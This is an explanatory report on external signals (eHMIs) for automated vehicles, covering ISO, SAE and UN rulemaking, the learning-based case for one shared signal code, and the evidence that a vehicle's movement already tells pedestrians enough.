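# Standard external signals for automated vehicles: the case for them, the objections, and the work at ISO

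## External signals on automated vehicles, and who sets the rules for them

External human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs, are lights, displays, projections and sounds on the outside of a vehicle that inform people nearby. Most work on them concerns automated vehicles, in which hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) do all the driving. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) identify the first known patent as one Google filed in 2013 for notifying pedestrians, and analyse 620 later publications. Several companies now use such signals on public roads, but the signals differ, and no International Standard prescribes a common one.

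Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a marked crossing with no traffic lights as two driverless cars from different makers approach, one from each side. The car from the left has a roof display with moving grey and white bars, which mean that the car is giving way. The car from the right shows a steady blue-green lamp, which means only that a computer is driving, so that car may or may not stop. Nothing on either car explains these signals, and someone who learned from the first car that a light means "safe to cross" could step out in front of the second.

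Pedestrians can doubt whether an automated vehicle will stop even when only one maker is involved. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test by Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, on his own street in San Francisco, where Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis (taxis without a driver). He would step onto the marked crossing, look at the Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. More than a dozen times it drove on.

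### What a human driver supplies

Pedestrians have more to go on when a person is driving. The driver's most certain signal is the car's movement, according to *Road Vehicles — Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2018), a report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Movement shows what the driver is actually doing. When a stopped driver lifts a foot off the brake of an automatic, the car creeps forward, and everyone nearby can see that the driver expects to go next. Drivers also wave, nod and look people in the eye. These signals are directed at one particular person, while a brake light is visible to everyone behind the car. German traffic law requires road users to settle matters this way when signs and rules are not enough.

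Eye contact has attracted the most research, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025) collects several of the studies. In one, 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers. In another, pedestrians who got a look back took it to mean that the driver had seen them. A third found that about 68% of drivers stopped when the pedestrian sought eye contact, against about 45% when the pedestrian did not. Pedestrians may look for a driver's eyes without needing to find them, and the third study measures the pedestrian's influence on the driver, which no lamp on a car can replace. Pedestrians tend to rely on eye contact when cars are slow and on the vehicle's behaviour when cars are fast.

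Automated vehicles have no driver to wave, nod or glance at other road users. Someone may still be sitting in the car without controlling it, so a friendly look through the windscreen may not indicate what the car will do. People can still watch how the vehicle moves, but its movement may be unfamiliar. ISO's 2025 guidance raises the possibility that automated systems will all come to slow down in the same standard way, which could work well in some regions and confuse people in others.

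*Designing for Trust in Urban Systems*, a talk by Waymo's head of user experience (Powell, 2025), describes how the company's cars show their intentions. Waymo's first approach is "legible motion", a term from robotics and animation for movement that makes an intention easy to read. At a four-way stop, for example, the car nudges forward to show that it is about to take its turn. But pedestrians told Waymo's researchers about an awkward moment when the car had stopped, or was just stopping, and they didn't know whether it had seen them. A stationary car can't signal through motion, so Waymo used the display on its roof for that case.

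The two approaches correspond to the distinction, found throughout the literature, between explicit and implicit communication. ISO defines explicit communication as behaviour that serves only to convey information. Turn signals and all eHMIs are explicit. Implicit communication also serves another purpose, such as moving the car along the road. Early braking, the standard example, slows the car and also lets a pedestrian see that it is slowing.

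### Mode, intent and instruction

Explicit signals can carry different messages. A mode signal, like the blue-green lamp on the car from the right, shows only that the automated system is driving. An intent signal, like the moving bars on the car from the left, shows what the vehicle will do next, such as yield or start moving. An instruction, like a display that reads "walk", directs the other person. ISO calls instructions "guidance".

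Instructions are the most contentious of these, because people other than the intended reader can see them. If the car from the left displayed the word "walk", a second pedestrian might also read it while the car from the right was still coming. Tran and colleagues find that reviews of the field mostly favour messages about the vehicle ("I am stopping"), called allocentric, over messages about the reader ("you can cross"), called egocentric. Pedestrians in experiments sometimes prefer egocentric messages, however.

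Real signals do not fit neatly into these categories. Powell explains that when a Waymo is waiting at a stop sign, its forward-facing display is meant to tell a pedestrian "we see you" and that it is okay to cross. The second message is close to an instruction. The first is an acknowledgment, which ISO's 2018 report lists separately from mode, intent and instruction. Powell admits that people often cannot tell whether a signal describes what the car will do or tells them to do something.

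### Why the level of automation matters

The message a vehicle needs depends partly on who is driving it. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale of driving automation that most of the industry uses, from level 0 (none) to level 5.

At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road. Pedestrians can still look for eye contact, and a lamp announcing automated driving would mislead them.

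At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam, and the human may look away but must take over on request. Other road users therefore see a person behind the wheel who may be watching a film. The car also switches between human and automated driving during a trip, so a mode signal would show which is in use.

A level 4 vehicle needs no human backup within its operating conditions, and level 5 would remove the limit on conditions. Robotaxis are level 4. With nobody at the wheel and no switching between human and automated driving, it is less obvious what a mode signal adds, and the pressing question is what the car will do next. ISO limits its 2025 guidance to ADS-dedicated vehicles, which are level 4 and 5 vehicles that only an automated system can drive, and assumes that their unusual design will make them easy to recognise. That assumption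 fits the robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, which looks unlike an ordinary car and, according to Zoox (2025), can do 75 mph in either direction. It fits Waymo's fleet less well, because many of Waymo's vehicles are Jaguar I-Paces, ordinary production cars with sensors on top.

### Who makes the rules

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow ISO and SAE International documents, but UN Regulations and national laws are binding in the places that apply them.

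ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Its committees publish several types of document with differing authority, three of which are relevant here. The current ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, set out what each type may contain and the vote needed to approve it. Only "participating members", the national bodies that have signed up to work actively in a committee, count towards the majorities below.

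| Document | What it may contain | Vote required | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only: no requirements, recommendations or permissions | Simple majority of participating members voting | No fixed limit |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Requirements, if the committee wants them; meant for urgent market needs | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
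| International Standard | Requirements, after a 12-week ballot of all national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit |

A PAS faces the same voting threshold as a Technical Report, so it ranks higher mainly because of what it can contain. The Directives also allow competing PAS on the same subject, provided that none of them conflicts with an existing International Standard. ISO could therefore publish two specifications for different lights, and only an International Standard would rule that out. ISO issued a Technical Report on external signals in 2018 and a PAS in 2025, both under earlier editions of the Directives. Both offer guidance without prescribing a signal. ISO must convert the PAS into another type of document or withdraw it by 2031.

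SAE International publishes "recommended practices", which are also voluntary. One of them, J3134, covers the ADS marker lamp, the exterior lamp that gives the mode signal. Documents like these can gain legal force when a regulator copies or cites them.

The binding international rules come from WP.29, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Its working party on lighting, GRE, drafts the requirements for lamps, and another, GRVA, handles automated vehicles. WP.29 adopts the finished text as a UN Regulation. Countries that sign up to a regulation use it to approve new vehicle types and accept one another's approvals. Some regulations already restrict designers. For example, Tran and colleagues note that UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white symbols in light that a vehicle projects onto the road.

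The United States and Canada write their own lighting rules. The American standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, limits the colours, positions, intensities and activation patterns of exterior lamps, which leaves little room for new kinds of lamp. Zhu (2023), Zoox's lighting manager, lists road projection, displays and directional sound as options for automated vehicles in the workshop presentation *The Crucial Role of Lighting in Sensing, Perception, and Communication*, but warns that some would need changes in regulation and that American rulemaking is often slower than in the EU or China. Tran and colleagues found only one country, Singapore, with a law in force specifically on automated vehicles' signals, and it covers trials. They also found a draft Chinese standard for marker lamps.

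### What is on the road

By 2018, companies were filling the gap with their own signals. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) described Ford test cars with a blinking screen above the windscreen and Drive.ai robotaxis in Dallas with panels that displayed English text. Uber was considering flashing lights, sounds and a projection. Researchers and designers proposed a wider variety of signals. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) catalogued 70 concepts and used 18 dimensions to describe them.

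The signals that reached daily service are plainer, but no more uniform. Waymo first used its roof dome, a ring of LEDs around the lidar sensor, to show riders' initials so that they could find the right car. It later added messages for other road users. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes the first two: moving grey and white rectangles when the car is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol when someone is crossing. Waymo (2023) has also used the dome to show that a passenger is getting out, a warning that matters most to cyclists.

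Zoox relies largely on lamps that people already know. Amazon, which owns Zoox, says the vehicle uses turn signals and brake lights to show other drivers its next move. Mercedes-Benz has won approval for turquoise marker lights, which show only that automated driving is on. In China, the large robotaxi operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement to communicate with other road users. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented eHMI in wide use there, but they searched only English-language publications and may have missed some.

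Older vehicle lights went through a similar phase. According to ISO's 2025 guidance, early turn signals burned steadily in green, yellow or red, some early stop lamps spelled out STOP, and others switched between green and red with the accelerator. SAE identified the advantage of flashing in 1937, but mechanical arms that swung out from the side of the car were still the dominant turn signal in Europe in the 1950s. Countries agreed on the first common UN conventions and brightness requirements for vehicle presence lamps in 1958, decades after electric lamps became commonplace.

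Some people want every automated vehicle to carry the same external signals, so that pedestrians have less to learn and less to work out at the kerb. Sceptics reply that a car's movement already gives pedestrians what they need, and that extra lights may distract them or lead them to trust the car too much. Others would standardise only a lamp showing that the automated system is driving. A fourth group wants common minimum rules for features such as colour, position and timing, with manufacturers free to decide the rest.

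## The case for one shared signal: less to learn and less to work out at the kerb

The case for giving every automated vehicle the same signals rests on how people learn. *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (2023), a set of 17 recommendations by a group from German universities, the German Aerospace Center and the car supplier Continental, argues that road users can build a matching "mental model" only if signals are consistent between manufacturers and traffic situations. A mental model is a working idea of what an automated vehicle is doing and will do next. Ideally, the signals would be the same worldwide, and a bus would yield with the same signal as a car. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) also calls for full consistency, to prevent confusion.

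"Cognitive-economy argument" is a label for this reasoning. The phrase comes from the psychology of categories, where Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, used it to explain how languages sort the world, while the German group writes of consistency and mental models. In steps, the argument is:

1. Someone at the kerb has little time and limited attention.
2. People recognise a familiar signal quickly but have to work out an unfamiliar one, which costs time and attention.
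3. They come to recognise a signal by meeting it repeatedly with the same meaning.
4. If each maker has its own code (its own set of signals and meanings), people meet each signal less often, and may meet one signal with two meanings.
5. So all makers should use one code.

### Time and attention

A pedestrian who looks up when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 50 metres away has 3.6 seconds before it arrives. In that time, they may have to judge its speed, check the other lane and keep hold of a child. ISO lists misinterpretation among the most common causes of pedestrian accidents.

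ISO's 2025 guidance also has an annex on multiple resource theory, developed by the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens. The theory treats attention as several limited supplies. Seeing and hearing draw on different supplies, and so do handling words and handling spatial information. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same supply, which is why it is easier to watch for cars while listening to the radio than while reading a message. The German group applies a similar idea when it advises that a bus about to leave a stop should add a sound to its light if the people waiting there are distracted.

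Wickens's theory supports the claim that attention is limited, but it raises a problem for adding lights to cars. A pedestrian judging an approaching car is already using visual attention, and a lamp on the bonnet competes for it. A new visual signal therefore helps only if people can read it with very little effort, so a lot depends on how much practice can reduce that effort.

### What consistent practice does

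The classic evidence comes from Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*. In the basic task, people memorised up to four characters, then searched for any of them in a rapid sequence of 20 frames. Under "consistent mapping", the memorised characters were always digits and the rest always consonants, so people always had to respond to a given character or always had to ignore it. Under "varied mapping", every character was a consonant, and a character people had to find on one trial could be one to ignore on the next.

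Performance dropped sharply with varied mapping as the number of characters grew, but the number hardly mattered with consistent mapping. Even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were searching in two ways. Controlled search is slow, deliberate and demanding, while automatic detection runs in parallel and takes attention only when a target appears.

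Digits and consonants are already familiar groups, which might explain the gap. So Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new people on consonants alone, with nine letters to find and nine to ignore. Hits rose from just over 50% to about 90% over 1,500 trials. All four reported rehearsing the letters hard for roughly the first 600 trials, then the effort gradually faded. By the end, they could do the task with frames lasting 120 milliseconds. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

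Pedestrians learn eHMIs through repetition too. In *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) showed 20 people simulated crossings with a single automated vehicle, whose display varied in colour, wording and form. They found a learning effect over time. Participants tended to look at the display before deciding, and to hesitate before doing what it proposed. That hesitation looks more like working a signal out than recognising it.

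The research on consistent practice supports a single shared code less strongly than it first appears to. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees learned well when nine different letters all called for the same response, but performed badly when a letter's meaning kept changing. If one maker shows that its car is yielding with moving white bars and another uses a green strip, pedestrians have two signals to learn, but each has one meaning. If two makers both use a pulsing strip, one for "I am stopping" and the other for "I am about to move", the same signal has two meanings. This is varied mapping, and practice won't help a pedestrian who cannot tell the two makes apart.

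Rosch's measure of this difference is cue validity, roughly the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. If every car with a pulsing strip is yielding, the strip's validity is 1. It stays at 1 if a second maker uses a green strip for yielding, though pedestrians then have two signals to learn. If half of the cars showing a pulsing strip are about to pull away, its validity is 0.5, and the strip is useless for deciding whether to cross. The German group describes existing eHMI designs as extremely varied and sometimes contradictory, so pedestrians could face both problems.

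Rosch's principle is that categories should give "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". One way to save effort is to ignore differences that do not matter for the task. A pedestrian needs to know whether a car will stop, not who built it, but if each maker has its own code, they must identify the maker to understand the signal. This is the strongest support Rosch's idea gives for a shared code. She also warns that her principles explain the categories a culture ends up with, not how individual minds process them. They therefore give a reason to think a shared code is well designed, but do not predict how quickly anyone will read it.

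### A worked example

To illustrate how much learning a shared code would save, suppose the code has three signals (say yielding, waiting and about to move), and a person needs nine encounters to learn each one. Suppose also that this person meets two automated vehicles a day, each showing one signal.

The number of encounters needed to learn the signals is the number of signals per code, times the number of codes, times the encounters needed per signal. Dividing that by the encounters per day gives the number of days. One shared code takes 3 × 1 × 9 = 27 encounters, or about 14 days. If five makers each use their own code, it takes 3 × 5 × 9 = 135 encounters, or about 68 days.

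Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon score an eHMI by the share of people who understand it after nine encounters. They took the number nine from a virtual-reality experiment in which participants met each signal nine times, so it is the point where testing stopped. They also list how quickly different people learn these signals as a gap in knowledge.

The example also assumes that encounters are spread evenly across makers and signals, that knowing one code doesn't help people learn another, that nobody forgets, and that people can learn what a signal meant by watching what the car does next. The result is sensitive to several of these assumptions.

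| What changes | One shared code | Five separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 14 days | 68 days |
| Twenty encounters a day | under 2 days | 7 days |
| Two encounters a month | 14 months | over 5 years |
| After the first code, each further one takes half the encounters | 14 days | 41 days |
| One maker has 80% of the vehicles and the other four have 5% each | 14 days | 17 days for the largest maker's code, 270 days for each of the others |
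| People understand every signal at first sight | none | none |

Someone who lives among robotaxis needs one extra week, once in a lifetime, to learn five codes instead of one, which is a poor reason to regulate. The burden falls on visitors, people in towns with few automated vehicles, and anyone who meets a rare make. The last row of the table is a real possibility, since Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon report that text displays needed no training in the experiment they drew on. But text can be hard to read from a distance, and some people won't know the language.

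Recognising a signal without effort also takes much more practice than understanding it. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees needed about 600 trials before the effort began to fade. At two encounters a day, this would take 300 days, even with a single code. Picking letters out of flashing frames is much harder than reading one lamp, so the figure is not a forecast. But if the goal is effortless recognition, dividing the practice among five codes adds far more than the 54 extra days in the example. If two of the codes use the same signal for different things, the effort never fades.

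### How vehicle lights became uniform

Turn signals and brake lights are the obvious precedent for a shared signal. ISO describes early coloured turn signals, lamps that spelled out STOP, and a patent submitted in 1909 for a light shaped like a hand, chosen because drivers then signalled by hand and people already knew the gesture. Early cars carried the same lamps as horse-drawn carriages. Many of these lamps showed red at the back, but some showed green on the left side and white on the right. One kind of stop lamp lit up SLOW when the driver pressed either the clutch or the brake, and STOP when the driver pressed both.

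Car signals took decades to standardise. *Enhanced Rear Lighting And Signaling Systems* (Lee, Wierwille and Klauer, 2002) traces the first automobile lighting standard to 1918, when SAE published one jointly with the Illuminating Engineering Society. Flashing turn signals were almost universal on new cars by 1965. By 1970 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had written many of SAE's voluntary standards into federal law. Drivers today understand a brake light without thinking about it, whoever made the car.

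This history shows that an industry can settle on one code and keep it, but nobody ran a comparison to measure the benefit. NHTSA has said flatly that "motor vehicle safety is best promoted by standardization of lighting signals", and attributes the benefit to wide public acceptance.

Convergence is still incomplete in North America. Rules elsewhere have long required amber rear turn signals, but US and Canadian rules allow red or amber, according to the trade publication Driving Vision News. American drivers have therefore had to read both colours for decades. An NHTSA analysis of state crash data found that amber signals led to 5.3% fewer crashes in which someone hits a vehicle from behind as it turns, merges, changes lanes or parks. This is evidence that amber is a better choice than red, but it doesn't show whether having both on the road causes harm.

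NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices and Associated Equipment* (1996) describes how the agency used the consistency argument to refuse a request in 1994. The Israeli company Baran had asked for permission to light a car's brake lamps whenever the driver lifted a foot sharply off the accelerator. Baran expected this to warn the driver behind 0.25 seconds sooner, but a German test on public roads measured a gain of only 0.10 seconds. In about a quarter of activations, the driver never touched the brake. NHTSA reasoned that people would learn that a brake light did not always mean braking and would start to discount it.

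The same reasoning applies to an eHMI that every maker has adopted. If cars show the yielding signal and then drive on, pedestrians will stop trusting it. NHTSA may still have overestimated the damage in Baran's case. Baran and its American partner later cited a fleet study for the Israeli government in which vehicles with the device had a 17.6% lower rate of rear-end crashes. If that figure is right, the device prevented collisions even though it made the meaning of the brake light less clear.

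### One code or none

Even if one shared code is easier to learn than many, having no code is easier still, because pedestrians then have nothing to learn. The case for any signal therefore also depends on it giving pedestrians information worth learning that they could not get from the way the car moves. Many researchers deny that it does.

Advocates have two replies. One is that automated vehicles have removed information that people relied on. ISO points out that road users have spent a lifetime learning to look for a driver's gestures, and that something may have to replace those gestures. This is a reasonable argument, but it has to be tested.

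The other reply is that makers are already putting signals on the road, so the only choice is between one code and several. But regulators can also ban the signals, which would spare pedestrians at least as much learning as a standard would. According to the German group, UN Regulation No. 48, which governs vehicle lamps in much of Europe and Asia, did not permit additional visual communication systems in 2023.

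### Which code, and when

The five steps don't help anyone choose a code, because any code would satisfy them if every maker used it, even a red light on the bonnet meaning "go ahead". To choose well, a standards body needs evidence on what people understand at first sight and can make out from a distance. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon used their 223-question method to compare four kinds of eHMI with vehicle movement alone, and the results favoured carefully designed movement combined with well-placed text. Their method also deducts points for each element that makers would have to keep the same, such as colour, timing or framing, because each one makes the code harder to share.

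A shared signal could become a habit that is hard to override, since Shiffrin and Schneider found that learned automatic responses are hard to ignore or suppress. A pedestrian who has learned to walk whenever a car shows the yielding signal may set off before checking the next lane, and a more uniform signal makes the habit stronger. The German group says designers must consider over-trust, as well as people who wrongly think a signal is meant for them. It suggests aiming the signal at the person the car has detected, but also calls for more research on streets with several road users.

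Another danger is that a standard could fix a poor code in place. Shiffrin and Schneider trained people to find certain letters and ignore others, then swapped the two sets after 2,100 trials. After the swap, the trainees did much worse than complete beginners. They had first taken about 900 trials to reach a 90% hit rate, and now needed about 2,100 to reach it again.

Vehicle lighting has been similarly slow to change. Lee and colleagues describe a 1969 study by Rudolf Mortimer in which the rear lights then in use did worse than all seven experimental alternatives. The next year Mortimer recommended green-blue tail lamps, amber turn signals and red brake lamps. More than thirty years later, American rules still did not require brake lamps to differ from turn signals in colour or position. Researchers also found that faster flashing made turn signals more noticeable, but regulators never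 raised the required rate.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices and Associated Equipment* (1998) sets out a policy that anyone who wants to change a required lamp must provide data showing a safety gain. Such data generally comes from large fleet tests, which few inventors can afford. A new lamp that does not affect the required ones needs no such proof. The policy is sensible, but it had an odd result, which NHTSA itself noticed. Makers could fit brake lights on the front of cars, which are similar to today's intent signals and from which NHTSA expected no benefit, but they could not try several ideas with more intuitive appeal. Volvo asked for a more permissive rule, but most of the others who commented supported NHTSA.

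Advocates can answer that standards do change, and that the easiest way to change them is to add something. The third brake light, mounted high in the centre, is a good example. NHTSA tried versions of it on 600 taxis that covered 40.7 million miles in total, then required it on cars from the 1986 model year. Lee and colleagues estimated that it prevents about 4% of rear-end crashes in the long term. It worked alongside the existing brake lamps and had the same meaning, so drivers had nothing to unlearn.

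The difficulty that Shiffrin and Schneider measured also arises when an old signal takes on a new meaning. A revised eHMI standard could avoid most of it by introducing a completely new signal. Replacing old vehicles would also be less of an obstacle than it was for brake lights. A 1967 estimate put the time needed to change rear lighting at up to seven years, mainly because of used cars, but the owner of a robotaxi fleet with programmable displays could switch its signals much sooner.

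This reply becomes weaker the longer standards bodies wait. Every maker that puts its own lights into service takes colours and patterns that a later standard might have used, and pedestrians near its cars start to learn that maker's meanings. Waymo's moving grey and white bars already mean "yielding". If a future standard gave moving bars another meaning, the people who had crossed in front of Waymo's cars most often would have the most to unlearn.

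## The case that vehicle movement already says enough

If pedestrians can already judge from a car's speed, distance and braking whether it will stop, they don't need to learn a signal code, standard or not. People cross in front of ordinary cars this way every day, including at night, when they cannot see the driver. An added light might help in the few encounters where the car's movement is unclear, but it would give pedestrians one more thing to look at in all the others.

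De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, give three arguments against eHMIs: vehicle movement is the dominant cue, so a missing driver does not need to be replaced with a signal; researchers cannot agree on a design; and the signals distract and confuse people and encourage over-reliance. They also give five arguments in favour, mostly in response to those three.

### Does a missing driver leave a gap?

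Many advocates of eHMIs assume that drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first through looks and gestures. Lee, Madigan and colleagues checked this at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic* (2020). Observers recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same stretch of road at about the same time. Nobody honked, and two drivers flashed their headlights. Observers could report on the hands of 475 drivers, 19 of whom gestured. Among the 144 pedestrians who answered questions after crossing, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

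The vehicles' movements varied much more. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, about three-quarters of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and just over half stopped. At the other five sites drivers had priority, and the share that stopped ranged from none to about a fifth.

These figures can be reconciled with the study in ISO's 2025 guidance, in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact, because the two studies counted different things. In the three European cities, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, but the observers could not tell whether they were looking at the driver or the bonnet. The observers had planned to record eye contact but dropped the category after a trial run. Only 27% of the pedestrians they questioned reported that a driver had looked back, yet most pedestrians crossed anyway.

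ISO's other finding, that drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who sought eye contact, matters less for automated vehicles, since a computer should stop without it. As *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) puts it, "We do not need to give robots 'the look.'"

De Winter and Dodou reply that eye contact matters in some situations. They cite a car park study by Uttley and colleagues, in which pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian looked at them, but were more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian didn't, which the researchers interpreted as hesitation. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, a driver's gaze made no difference while the car was far away but a large one when it was slowing or waiting. Nobody wanted to cross in front of a car that was pulling away,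 whether or not the driver was looking at them.

The roads in the European study had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and the researchers expect more gestures at low speeds and in deadlocks. A newer American study is consistent with this. Pipkorn and colleagues (2025), introduced in Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* (Transportation Research Part F), modelled driver and pedestrian movement, gaze and waving. Drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, usually early on. The rate was lowest at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the rules already settle who goes first. These cues include glances, so the 60% does not contradict the 4% of drivers who gestured in Europe.

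People can also misread a vehicle's movement. De Winter and Dodou point to an analysis of 56 European crashes at intersections, in which 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle and misjudged what it would do. Some thought the driver had noticed them. A sample of crashes cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because it leaves out every crossing that went well. It is also unclear whether a light would have prevented these crashes. A car that had not detected a cyclist would not show a yielding signal, and the cyclist would have had to read its absence as a warning.

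### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Rothenbücher and colleagues tested this more directly by disguising a driver as a car seat, so that a Volkswagen with no external display appeared to drive itself around the Stanford campus. They filmed 67 people meeting it at a crossing and a traffic circle, and interviewed 30, of whom 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver. Only two of the 67 walked around the car to avoid it, both on the day when the driver approached faster, braked later and briefly started again after stopping. The researchers concluded that most people could probably do without special lights, though a warning might help the few who come too close.

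*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a similar test in everyday traffic. Everyone crossed in front of the car without a signal, and some never noticed that it seemed driverless.

In *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a hidden driver took a car around the University of Nottingham's campus with one of three displays or none. The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and surveyed 64. Of the 43 who said they had been waiting to cross, 25 had not noticed the display before they crossed, and only 10 said it had influenced them. The car's speed, distance or position made up more than 80% of the answers about what had mattered most. People looked at the car for 2.9 seconds when it had the most elaborate display, a face with moving eyes and a smile, compared with 1.9 seconds when it had none. With the face, they also took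 almost a second longer to cross, and some stopped to take a photograph.

Yet when people in the survey were asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, 25 of 35 answers named gestures, lights, sounds or some other explicit signal, even though most of those who gave these answers had just managed without one.

This is good evidence that pedestrians can do without a signal when the car behaves well. It is weaker evidence about the moments when they are unsure, because the Nottingham car gave way to everyone, so a pedestrian could ignore its display without consequence.

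Some studies do find a change in behaviour. A Dutch field study of 130 people, reported in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), confirmed that pedestrians act differently around a car with a hidden driver. Lee and Domeyer report that people in German traffic set off sooner in front of an apparently driverless car and turned their heads towards it more often, though only 18.7% identified it as automated. In a Dutch study, 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted, and 98% did when asked. People who don't notice that the driver is missing are unlikely to be waiting for a signal from one.

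People who live among robotaxis are now a better guide than students meeting a prop, because novelty wears off. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 Americans who regularly encounter driverless cars. Several judged what the cars would do from their slowing and creeping. One was confident about crossing because a car "always slows down the same way". Advocates of a shared code want lights to provide that kind of consistency. But others still looked for eye contact, and one felt less safe because the car had not acknowledged them. These are people's own accounts, so they show that both reactions exist but not how common each is.

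### No agreed design

Another objection in de Winter and Dodou's review is that researchers cannot settle even basic questions. Specialists warn against displaying "WALK", but in tests people understand such text quickly. Cyan is popular because it seems neutral, yet some shades look green. Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one car, so they cannot show what happens when two cars signal at once. Lee, Madigan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the same combination of a pulsing light and a fast sound came out as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". De Winter and Dodou think it conceivable that nobody will ever resolve these problems and that the right answer is no eHMI at all.

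Arguing against a standard because people disagree about designs is circular, since a standard is meant to settle that disagreement. The disagreement is a better reason to suspect that the evidence does not yet favour any candidate.

De Winter and Dodou counter that signals can convey things other than yielding that braking does not convey well, such as the driving mode or the fact that the car has detected someone. In a virtual-reality experiment by Epke and colleagues, a car that answered a pedestrian's hand gesture with "I SEE YOU" let the pedestrian stop gesturing sooner. A parked car could also warn a pedestrian about another vehicle that the pedestrian cannot see. De Winter and Dodou add that people may need standards and training to understand vehicle movement too, when the way of driving is unfamiliar.

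### Distraction and misplaced trust

Outside the laboratory, pedestrians often fail to see eHMIs. De Winter and Dodou cite a test in busy traffic in which many people never noticed a light strip, and another in which people looked at the car no more often when it had a signal. They also list messages that people misread, including arrows, a red lamp and the word "GO", which could mean that the car is about to go or that the pedestrian should. Some people mistook lights for sensors. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) found in virtual reality that a signal improved the interaction for some pedestrians but might also distract them more. It proposes a display that adapts as the encounter develops.

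The strongest evidence in favour of external signals comes from an experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), which de Winter and Dodou describe. Twenty-eight people in virtual reality held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The approaching car started braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres short of them. Its signal changed to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Every type of signal did better than none, and the largest gain came at 50 metres, before the car had begun to slow. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because a car can display a plan that a human driver would keep private. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked having no signal last.

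Support for external communication is weaker in field studies. When Forke and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had encountered an automated shuttle with a display, 17 called such communication necessary, 8 called it helpful and 5 saw no need for it. Sixteen thought the display had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, and 14 noticed no difference.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues also used virtual reality to test what happens when the signal is wrong. Pedestrians repeatedly met cars with a light strip that lit up to show the car would stop. At the 19th encounter the strip lit up but the car kept going. Many people stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car. This could happen on a real street even with a working light, because a car might fail to detect one pedestrian while correctly signalling that it is stopping for another further along.

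In one of the papers Lee and Domeyer introduce, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when a car's signal contradicts its motion. When the car displayed a yielding signal but did not yield, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely. None did when the car had no signal, or had a light that showed only its automated status. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, and the experiment took place in virtual reality, where nobody risks injury, but the result agrees in direction with Kaleefathullah's.

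The benefit De Clercq reported and the accidents Kaleefathullah reported have the same cause. A yielding signal helps most before the car brakes, when the pedestrian has no other evidence to go on and so cannot check the signal. Lighting the lamp only once the car is visibly slowing removes much of the danger but also the largest benefit. This is the strongest argument for relying on movement. Braking can mislead too, as it did when the Stanford car stopped and started again, but people could see the car start. One pedestrian told the interviewers about stopping to wait when it did.

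### Braking that people can read

Ordinary braking could be a clearer signal to pedestrians. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual-reality study in which people crossed between two cars, the second of which sometimes slowed down. In those trials, 51% of crossings began before the car slowed, 18% while it was slowing, and 31% only after it had stopped. So nearly two-thirds of the people who did not cross early waited for the car to stop.

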